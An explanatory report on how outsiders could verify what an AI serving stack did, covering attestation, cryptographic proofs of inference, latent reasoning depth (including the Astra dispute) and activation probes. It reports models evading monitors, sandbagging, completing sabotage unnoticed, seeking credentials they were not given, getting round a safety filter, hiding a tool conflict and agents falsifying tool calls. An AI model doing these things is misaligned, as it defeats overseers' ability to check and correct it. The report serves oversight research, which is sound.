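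The formula has no separate term for hidden instructions. Camargo adds them, along with the document retrieval system, in a longer list of components that a provider could commit to. This addition is essential in the loan case because, without it, the statement could match whether or not the software had inserted the instruction about employment gaps.

If the hardware is secure and the manufacturer's keys are safe, an attestation proves that a program with particular hashes was running in the sealed environment at a particular time. It doesn't prove that the program is fair, lawful or good. A hash doesn't show what an instruction says, so someone still has to read the text to find, for example, an instruction to penalise employment gaps. Camargo's proposal therefore includes independent reviewers who compare the attested configuration with what the provider has declared.

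An attestation also doesn't automatically cover a particular reply. If it identifies only the program, the provider could run that program on one machine and answer the bank from another. To prevent this, the sealed environment has to sign the request, the reply and the hashes together. The bank could then prove which model declined application 5521.

The slowdown from running a model in a sealed environment seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one chip with and without a sealed environment. With 64 requests at once, the sealed version produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start replying. With a single request at a time, it produced about 15% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown could be different for larger models spread over many chips.

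The main objections concern trust. Song argues that attestation just transfers the customer's trust from the provider to the chip manufacturer, its software and the chip's resistance to physical attacks. Attestation also ties providers to particular chips, and Song notes that the confidential-computing designs for graphics chips don't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. Overseers might accept relying on a chip manufacturer, since it has less reason than the provider to lie about which model handled a loan. But they need to know which hashes to expect, so the provider has to publish its serving code or let somebody inspect it.

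### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof does not require trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which works like a hash. It then sends each reply with a proof that this model computed it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the weights secret.

To build such a proof, the provider turns every step of the computation into equations, which the verifier checks at random points. A false computation has a negligible chance of passing. The equations have to hold exactly, but language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding varies with the hardware and the batch. Most systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version.

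Generating proofs has quickly become more efficient. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for models of about 32 billion weights. An older system, zkLLM, is a common point of comparison.

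| System | Model | Proving time | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kilobytes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip | About 141 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens per second on one chip | 18.8 megabytes | Yes |

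The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figures come from Solberg. The systems prove somewhat different things, so their times aren't directly comparable.

Making a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Such overheads would be far too expensive for a chat service, but a bank could easily afford a few cents to document an €8,000 loan.

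The limits of the proof systems are therefore a bigger obstacle for the bank than price. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal them, so a provider with a secret model couldn't use it. FlashProve hides the weights but handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, fewer than the 1,186 output tokens in the sample response from OpenAI's guide. By default it checks a single token, on the assumption that the model outputs its most likely token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling.

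The whole-number versions also behave slightly differently from the originals. Sable's version of the Qwen2.5 model has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so it establishes nothing about a provider that keeps serving the original.

Some methods are faster because they check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all of a model's activations, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a selected path through the network. A customer can check them in about 12 milliseconds. Because most of the computation goes unchecked, a provider that altered only a small part of it could escape detection in any one check.

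Song's design also checks random samples, but it works with the arithmetic that providers normally use. It commits the provider to hidden instructions and a sampling rule as well as the weights, which would cover the disputed instruction in the loan case. So far Song has produced a full proof only for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took about 450 seconds. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this because the design targets providers that save money by cutting computation on a large scale. The gap is serious for a loan decision, where the single token "decline" can settle the outcome.

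### How ready these remedies are

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. They range from counting tokens to shutting down a deployment. Ansari rates each one on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product | 15 |
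| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling | 2 |
| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, with roughly five to ten years of work to do | 2 |
| Speculative | The mechanism exists only as an idea | 1 |

The total of fifteen is less encouraging than it sounds, because the top rating means only that the technology is on sale, not that a regulator could rely on the results. For example, signed tool calls count as deployable, although today's signatures let a provider recognise its own records but don't let outsiders verify them.

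The mechanisms that would let an outsider check the serving layer score lower. Ansari rates attestation from trusted execution environments as near-term. Cloud companies already sell these environments, but none of the four providers in the study offers attested replies through its model interface. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware-backed certificates for individual outputs require R&D.

The rating of five to ten years for proofs may already be too pessimistic for occasional, high-stakes decisions. Ansari based it on the amount of computation needed to produce proofs for frontier models, two months before Anthropic released FlashProve. An overhead of 70 to 95 times is still too high for everyday use, and no provider in the taxonomy sold such proofs.

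The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five and was one point more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating could shift these figures considerably.

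Ansari also assesses whom each mechanism would work against, combining three levels of resources with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model. The mechanisms work best against users with few resources, where thirteen of the twenty are adequate. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none is adequate and seventeen are inadequate. Such a deployer controls the machines that produce the evidence, and may be able to attack the chips or forge records before outsiders see them.

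The bank's provider could lose customers or be taken to court, so a signed configuration log and attested replies could supply much of the evidence needed to establish what its serving layer did to the application. Two governments verifying each other's use of AI would need other evidence too, such as data centre inspections.

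## Computation in activations that is never written down

A signed configuration log and attested replies could establish which model handled the loan application and which instructions it received. They would not show how the model evaluated the application, because it did that in its activations. How much work a model can do there depends largely on how many sequential steps it can take before it has to write something down.

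### How many steps a model can take without writing

Computers can split some tasks into parts and work on them at the same time. To add up 1,024 numbers, a computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. Other tasks have steps that must be done in order. Suppose a computer starts with 27 and, 50 times in a row, halves the number if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra processors help little.

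Language models run many computations in parallel, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it, so a model with L layers can take only about L steps in a row for each token it produces. This limit, called *serial depth*, is the number of computations the model can run one after another before it must write something down.

A model can take more steps in a row than one forward pass allows if it writes down intermediate results. Once it has written that the first ten steps lead from 27 to 214, the next forward pass can start from 214. A 100-layer model that writes 500 tokens can take up to 50,000 steps in a row, but at least once every 100 steps the result has to pass through a token that people can read.

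Developers can increase the number of steps a model takes without writing anything down. If the software runs the 100 layers twice before picking a token, the model can take about 200 steps. If the software instead feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input, without picking a token, ten passes through the layers allow about 1,000 steps.

One reason to try keeping computation in activations is that a token carries very little information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 passes on about 17 bits, while an internal state of 5,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 80,000 bits.

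The limit matters more for long plans than for a simple decision like the one about the loan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results in complexity theory suggesting that, if widely believed conjectures hold, a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass.

### Measuring serial depth

Counting layers is a rough measure, because designs differ in how much each layer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count elementary operations instead. They treat the model's computation as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, or applies a simple function to one. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

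A tiny piece of a network might have four inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, which takes one step because all four multiplications can happen at once. It then adds the four products in pairs, which takes two steps, and applies a function to the sum, which takes one more, so its depth is four.

*Opaque serial depth* is the longest stretch of such work between points that people can read. In a standard model, those points are the tokens:

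opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of Depth(u)

Depth(u) = min, over circuits C that compute u from earlier readable points, of the longest path in C

The formula uses the depth of the shallowest circuit because a programmer could write the same network with needless extra steps, which would make it deeper. It excludes enormous circuits because a table listing the right output for every possible input would make any model look shallow. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so the researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that works, which gives an upper limit on the true depth.

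For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, these upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many weights, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Text length has even less effect. The smallest model's bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight operations.

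The researchers also published a program that computes a bound in seconds, though its bounds are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand. It needs only the model's architecture, so a developer can run it before training.

The results depend heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point alone, and whether training taught the model to imitate human text there. Tokens count as readable for now, but much more reinforcement learning could change that. Even a readable point gives only a snapshot of the computation and falls far short of explaining it.

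Redwood Research has turned the idea into a more specific standard for companies to report. A point counts as readable only if the model produces ordinary tokens there and first learned their meaning from material that people can understand. Tokens that developers invent for the model's own use don't qualify. Ordinary tokens count even if reinforcement learning has made the reasoning illegible, because Redwood wants a figure that companies can determine before training. A low figure therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through text, but people may not be able to follow it.

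For a standard model, Redwood gives this approximation, with both logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Width is how many numbers each layer holds per token, and length is the number of tokens in the text. For 100 layers, 5,000 numbers per token and 100,000 tokens, the result is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running the layers twice would raise it to 17,200, and ten linked passes would raise it to 86,000. Redwood says that no open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

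A regulator that wanted to limit how many operations a model can perform in a row without text would also have to prescribe how to count them, because figures are comparable only if people use the same method. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, discusses a threshold proposed by the researcher Fabien Roger. Under his proposal, a model no longer relies mainly on text once it can perform more than 100,000 operations in a row without it. Roger counts about 400 operations for one pass through GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, so the threshold would allow 250 passes. Redwood's formula gives about 8,000 operations per pass for a model of that size, so the same threshold would allow about 12.

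### Designs that leave more unwritten

The table applies the simpler count, in layers, to a 100-layer model. The numbers of passes, tokens, decisions and agents are invented.

| Design | What bypasses the text | Layers in a row without text | What the transcript still contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Nothing beyond a single forward pass | 100 | All the written reasoning |
| Recurrent depth, two loops | Results that return to the lower layers before the next token | 200 | Written reasoning, possibly less of it |
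| Continuous internal states, ten passes | States that replace written tokens | 1,000 | The request and the answer, with a gap between them |
| Internal states passed along with the text, 1,000 tokens | A state that accompanies each token | 100,000 | Full text, which no longer has to carry the results |
| Memory stored as vectors, 5,000 decisions | Memories that the model reads and rewrites | At least 500,000 | The text of each decision |
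| Agents exchanging internal states, a chain of 20 | The content of their messages | At least 2,000 | Who sent something to whom, and when |

*Recurrent depth* models, also called looped transformers, repeat some or all of their layers before producing each token. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the depth by k. A model looped twice can have the same depth as an ordinary model with twice as many layers, so the loop itself doesn't make a model hard to monitor.

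A provider may be able to change a model's number of loops after training. The research model Huginn, for example, can run with up to 64. Where this is possible, the loop count is a setting in the serving layer. The provider's configuration log should record it, because an investigator who replays a case with a different number of loops is running a different computation.

In *continuous latent reasoning*, the model takes its final internal state as its next input instead of a token. Meta's Coconut is the best-known example. By Redwood's measure, 1,000 such steps make a computation 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass.

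*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design that passes an internal state from one token to the next while the model continues to write. The text would no longer limit what information the model can carry forward. The model could keep an unwritten plan from the first token of its reply to the last, and someone reading the transcript might notice nothing unusual.

Both designs also make replays harder. With a standard model, an investigator can recompute the activations from the weights and the recorded text. If internal states have replaced the text, the investigator has to recompute them in order from the start, and small rounding differences can build up. Saving the states would avoid this, but at 80,000 bits each they take up far more space than tokens.

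*Vector memory* stores information as lists of numbers, whereas today's agents mostly store text. Suppose the bank's agent updates such a memory after every application. Its decision on application 5521 could then depend on something it learned from application 12, even though neither file mentions it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that depth then has no fixed limit, because the model can read a memory, work on it and write it back any number of times. Redwood finds this somewhat less worrying than continuous latent reasoning because the loop is slower, but still counts it as a concern. To replay the decision, an investigator would need a copy of the memory from just before it was made. The bank would also struggle to delete one applicant's data, because thousands of applications would have shaped the same numbers.

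Agents could exchange internal states too. METR reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face largely because the agents had written their messages in words. If they had sent each other vectors, METR could still have seen from a log which agents were in contact, but it could not have read the assignments that one agent gave to hundreds of others. Redwood acknowledges that its measure handles this case poorly. If the agents are already deeply recurrent, switching their messages from text to internal states may barely change the measured value, even though overseers could no longer read the messages.

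Depth also does not reflect changes in the kind of text a model writes. Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. If only tokens pass between rounds, the model counts as shallow on both measures. Redwood still expects the drafts to be less legible than ordinary written reasoning, because the model can change the whole text in each round.

### The dispute over Astra

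A public dispute over these designs began on September 1, 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to an anonymous source, OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. The article linked the technique to better performance and warned that Astra and similar models would reveal less of their thinking. Fortune (2026) explained that the method can also reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, which is valuable because many businesses complain about the cost of advanced models.

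Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim quotes him and a blunter reaction from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He also reports that some researchers oppose even small steps that trade monitorability for performance, because such steps weaken the norm against doing so.

Greenblatt drew this concern from the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had falsified tool calls. Those agents had to do much of their planning in text. Greenblatt argued that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could build an elaborate false record without the plan appearing in their written reasoning. For example, they might hide a real command inside a harmless-looking one and have their own software decode it.

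Others thought the technique mattered less than the reaction implied. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. A model that does more computation between tokens may need to write fewer tokens, but the same is true of a larger ordinary model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied that "confused reporting" could push developers into a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He put the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its 2023 model. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

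The two camps had agreed on much of this a year earlier. TNW (2026), a technology news site, noted that people on both sides had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

### What "within a factor of two" settles

If Pachocki's figure is right, it rules out the most alarming interpretation of the report, that Astra runs hundreds of full-depth passes between tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if GPT-4 had 100, Astra's depth would be at most that of an ordinary model with about 200. A plan that took many thousands of steps would still have to pass through text. Because the figure is a ratio, it also avoids most of the problems from different counting methods, provided OpenAI counted both models the same way.

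Outsiders can't verify the figure, though, because OpenAI hasn't published either model's weights. The figure also applies only to Astra as currently configured. Greenblatt objected that a recurrent model might have a "dial" set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily improve Astra's performance by running many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to build much deeper models later. The published statements don't answer either question.

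Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without writing had jumped. It apparently had, judging by the UK AISI maths tests. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying after the release that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

A small increase in a model's depth could greatly increase what it can do without writing anything down. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, based on open-weight models, that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do this way. If that relationship held, a model with twice as many layers could do tasks about six times as long. The estimate is shaky because deeper models also tend to differ in other ways, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Still, doubling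 the depth could far more than double the length of task a model can do without leaving a written record for an overseer to check.

The researcher Geoffrey Irving made a more general objection. He had asked experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, and they agreed that a limit on depth is of little use unless it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". If he meant hundreds of layers, which is the post's interpretation, the objection applies to ordinary large models as well as to Astra.

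Evidence from November supports this worry about ordinary models. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) showed that multi-step latent computation can determine a model's output without leaving any sign in its written reasoning.

So Pachocki's figure is good evidence that Astra still needs text for long reasoning, but not that its text reliably records any particular decision. The bank's agent could refuse a loan for a reason it never wrote down, even if its model had half of GPT-4's depth.

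### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI released Astra two days after the report. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

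OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, as one would expect if the model can do short chains of work in its activations but not long ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports OpenAI's view that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

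The company stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The count alone doesn't show whether Astra misbehaved less, which would be reassuring, or revealed less in its reasoning and so received fewer flags for the same conduct.

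On 6 September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) went further than his first reply. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line between text it trains on and text it leaves alone.
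- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

None of these causes requires recurrent depth, but the November study from OpenAI found that some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Redwood considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. An overseer would therefore miss part of the problem by watching only for recurrent designs or by dismissing architecture.

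Pachocki still hopes to make written reasoning more informative and wants to combine it with monitors that read a model's activations. He expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring.

### Whether latent reasoning will displace text

Those who expect latent reasoning to replace written reasoning argue that language is a slow way for a model to pass results to itself, and that competition rewards any company that finds a faster one. Models are also getting better at working without text. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year.

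Some of the practical obstacles may be shrinking as well. Standard models are efficient to pretrain because they can process all the tokens of a text at the same time. Many designs that carry an internal state forward have to process tokens in order, which slows large training runs. *Full-bandwidth transformer* presents a way to train on all positions in parallel. The forum post on Astra adds that developers now use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, where a model has to generate its attempts token by token anyway. Sequential training would then be less of a disadvantage.

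The evidence against displacement comes mainly from attempts to build looped models. Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, averaged 32 loops in training. A later model, Ouro, used four, and Loopie, the largest publicly described looped model at 20 billion weights, used two. In some small experiments, performance got worse or collapsed as the number of loops grew. Researchers have also long found that, for the same amount of computation, adding weights works better than adding loops. The post's author had an AI model compile much of this summary and had not read most of the papers, so the details deserve some caution, but the figures show no trend towards hundreds of loops.

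Continuous latent reasoning has generally done worse than written reasoning in models with more than about a billion weights, although adding repeated layers seems to help. Redwood finds that the depth of open-weight models has barely grown in recent years. Developers have instead made models more capable by having them write more.

Both sides could be right, since models may keep reasoning in text on long tasks while doing a growing share of shorter tasks in their activations. Small changes could still matter, because Redwood estimates that doubling depth through looping equals years of growth in ordinary models. A looped model could also become much deeper without a new design, whereas a standard model has to be built and trained with the extra layers from the start.

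The disagreement depends largely on whether many loops would be worth using in a frontier model. Public experiments can't settle this because they have used models with at most about 20 billion weights. OpenAI and its competitors can run larger experiments, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

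## What measurements of activations can establish

Computation that a model leaves out of its text still happens in its activations, and whoever runs the model can record them. These recordings become evidence only when someone connects them to a disputed question, such as whether an applicant's address affected a refusal. Researchers do this by training classifiers on the activations, changing the activations and observing the output, or having another model describe the activations in words. The results can support claims of very different strength.

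| Claim | In the loan case | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A property is present in the activations | The activations show which district the applicant lives in | A probe that works on new cases, or a description in words that another method confirms |
| The property influenced the output | Changing that part of the activations changes how often the model refuses | A causal test with a control |
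| The property explains the output | The district accounts for the refusal better than the debts or the employment gap do | Causal tests of the rival causes as well, and an account of the steps in between that predicts the results |

It is often trivial to find that a model's activations contain a piece of information. The loan application includes the applicant's address, so we would expect the activations to reflect it. A provider that found the applicant's district there would learn almost nothing about why the model refused the loan.

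### How a probe works

A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The x values are the activations at one layer, d is their number, and the probe learns the w values and the constant b. With three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and b = −0.6, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5 and the score is 0.62. If the threshold is 0.6, the probe raises an alarm. For a longer text, the simplest version averages the weighted sums over all tokens before adding b.

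*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran labelled prompts through the model, saved the activations from a middle layer, and adjusted each probe's weights so that its scores matched the labels as closely as possible, without changing the model. They then chose the score threshold for flagging a prompt on a separate validation set, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Finally, they measured the errors on a third set that deliberately included unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

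In the last step, the plain linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of those in very long ones, where averaging over so much harmless code hid the signal. A redesigned probe that looks for the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, but 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as stories. The redesigned probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.7% of legitimate questions about security.

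A probe's error rate therefore depends on the kind of case. An overseer who hears that a probe is "97% accurate" needs to know what kind of case that figure applies to and whether the disputed case is of that kind.

### Why most alarms about rare misconduct are false

Even a very good probe produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Take a probe that catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and let one case in 10,000 be bad. In a million cases, the results would be:

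| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or 0.94%. The general formula is:

share of true alarms = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 10,500. Google DeepMind's redesigned probe does only slightly better than the example. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 78 of its alarms would be true.

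A provider that closed accounts based on such alarms would punish about 105 innocent users for each guilty one, so an alarm alone can't justify a sanction. It is still enough to justify a closer look, because the flagged cases are about 1% of the total and contain 95 of the 100 bad ones. Blocking a single reply is harder to justify than a closer look but easier than closing an account, since a wrongly blocked user loses little and can rephrase the question.

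A second check helps less than one might expect. If a reviewing model caught 90% of the flagged bad cases and wrongly confirmed 1% of the good ones, about 86 bad and 100 good cases would remain, so more than half of the people still under suspicion would be innocent. The result would be worse if the same harmless prompts tended to set off false alarms in both checks. Taylor recommends research into which monitoring methods are likely to fail together.

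The same alarm justifies much more confidence that misconduct occurred when other evidence already points to it. If an investigator put the probability of misconduct at 50% before looking at the probe, an alarm would raise it to 99%. This holds only if the probe's error rates apply to cases of that kind and the earlier suspicion came from a source other than the probe.

### Probes in use

Google has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Running the probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model on every prompt. The published tests cover users' prompts, so they don't show how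 well such probes would detect misconduct by the model itself.

A newer probe from the AI company Reflection AI also reads the activations while the model is working. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless examples. The probe reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra chip.

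Those figures depend on labels from another language model. Passages that the model could not label as harmful or harmless were left out of the test, so the results provide little information about borderline cases. They are still good evidence that a probe can beat a text monitor at detecting a type of misuse that developers can describe in advance.

### Changing an internal state

A probe can't show influence, because a property can be present without doing anything. To test for influence, researchers run the model, alter its activations partway through and let the remaining layers finish:

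h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations and v is a direction associated with some property. Researchers can find v by averaging the activations over inputs that have the property and subtracting the average over similar inputs that lack it. The number α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the property.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates the method with an experiment by Anthropic researchers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin", and an internal state associated with Texas appeared to become active before it answered. The researchers replaced that internal state with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the internal state for Texas had played no part in the original answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer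 in this way.

This comes close to an explanation, because the researchers had an account of the steps and used it to predict correctly what a change would do. But it took a great deal of human work for one prompt. The researchers found the states using a substitute model, trained to imitate the original in a form that is easier to read. Testing the prediction on the original model reduces the risk of errors introduced by the substitute but doesn't remove it.

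A causal test needs a control, because any disturbance to the activations might change the output. So Anthropic also adds random directions, or directions for irrelevant contrasts such as a train arriving versus leaving, and checks that these have a smaller effect.

Without such a test, it is hard to guess even whether a pattern of activations encourages or discourages a behaviour. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's testing, describes a run in which an early version searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given. During the search, a *feature* (a direction in the activations that researchers have labelled) for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strongly amplifying this feature made the model stop and refuse, though one might have expected it to drive the search. Suppressing it also reduced the search, because the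 model then went about the task by ordinary means. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it.

In the loan case, the provider might swap the internal state that represents the applicant's district and see refusals fall from 95 in 100 to 88. The district would then have some influence, but far less than the employment gap, whose removal cut refusals from 95 to 10. Internal tests are more useful than editing the application when a property appears on no single line, such as an ethnic background that the model infers from the name, employer and street together.

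### Describing activations in words

Probes and causal tests both require somebody to think of the property first. A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models at Anthropic to produce readable descriptions. One model turns a list of activations into a short English text. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original, and the researchers measure success as:

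variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped investigators find causes that they could then confirm. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand, and a separate causal analysis supported this. A log of the run would have shown a successful tool call followed by an answer, and an auditor could easily have assumed that the answer came from the tool.

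But the descriptions contain false statements about the text the model was reading, and these did not become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and checking them by other means. In one such check, they took a description suggesting that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse" in the description. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model switched rhymes about half the time.

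Šekrst and Geld object that a description can score well without being true, because the second model only needs enough information to identify the state. A description might say "responds to postcodes in poor districts, which the model is using to estimate risk". The first half could be enough to rebuild the activations, and the second half could be wrong with little or no effect on the score. They worry that a regulator will treat such text as testimony, or conclude from its absence that the model did nothing wrong.

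They are right about what the score proves. The "rabbit" experiment supports a claim of influence because the researchers changed the model's state and its output changed. A high score alone would not have supported that claim. The descriptions are still useful as leads, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them. Descriptions of hidden aims are the hardest to check because nobody has an independent record of what a model "believes".

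*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator could ask one whether the activations represented the applicant's district. The answer would be a plain sentence with no indication of how certain it was, a problem that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines. A "no" would be especially weak evidence, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that these models can fail to report particular concepts even when they are present in the activations.

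### Internal evidence in Anthropic's Mythos assessments

Anthropic used several of these methods on Claude Mythos Preview to see whether it recognised tests without writing that it did. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test. In most of those turns, the signs appeared only in descriptions of its activations. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In transcripts from real use inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs.

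The difference suggests that the method detects something real, but a probe built for the same purpose was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both methods flagged. When it suppressed the relevant directions in an early version of the model, the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests, which supports the claim that these directions influence its behavior.

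Different measurements of a model's activations can also suggest different conclusions about the same act. In one run, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model instead left a place for the setting, with a comment telling the user to add it. Features linked to secrecy and evasion were active while it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned neither. Yet the descriptions of its activations presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model represented itself as getting round a check, but did not represent doing so as wrong. A court trying to establish anything like intent would get a different impression depending on which measurement it saw.

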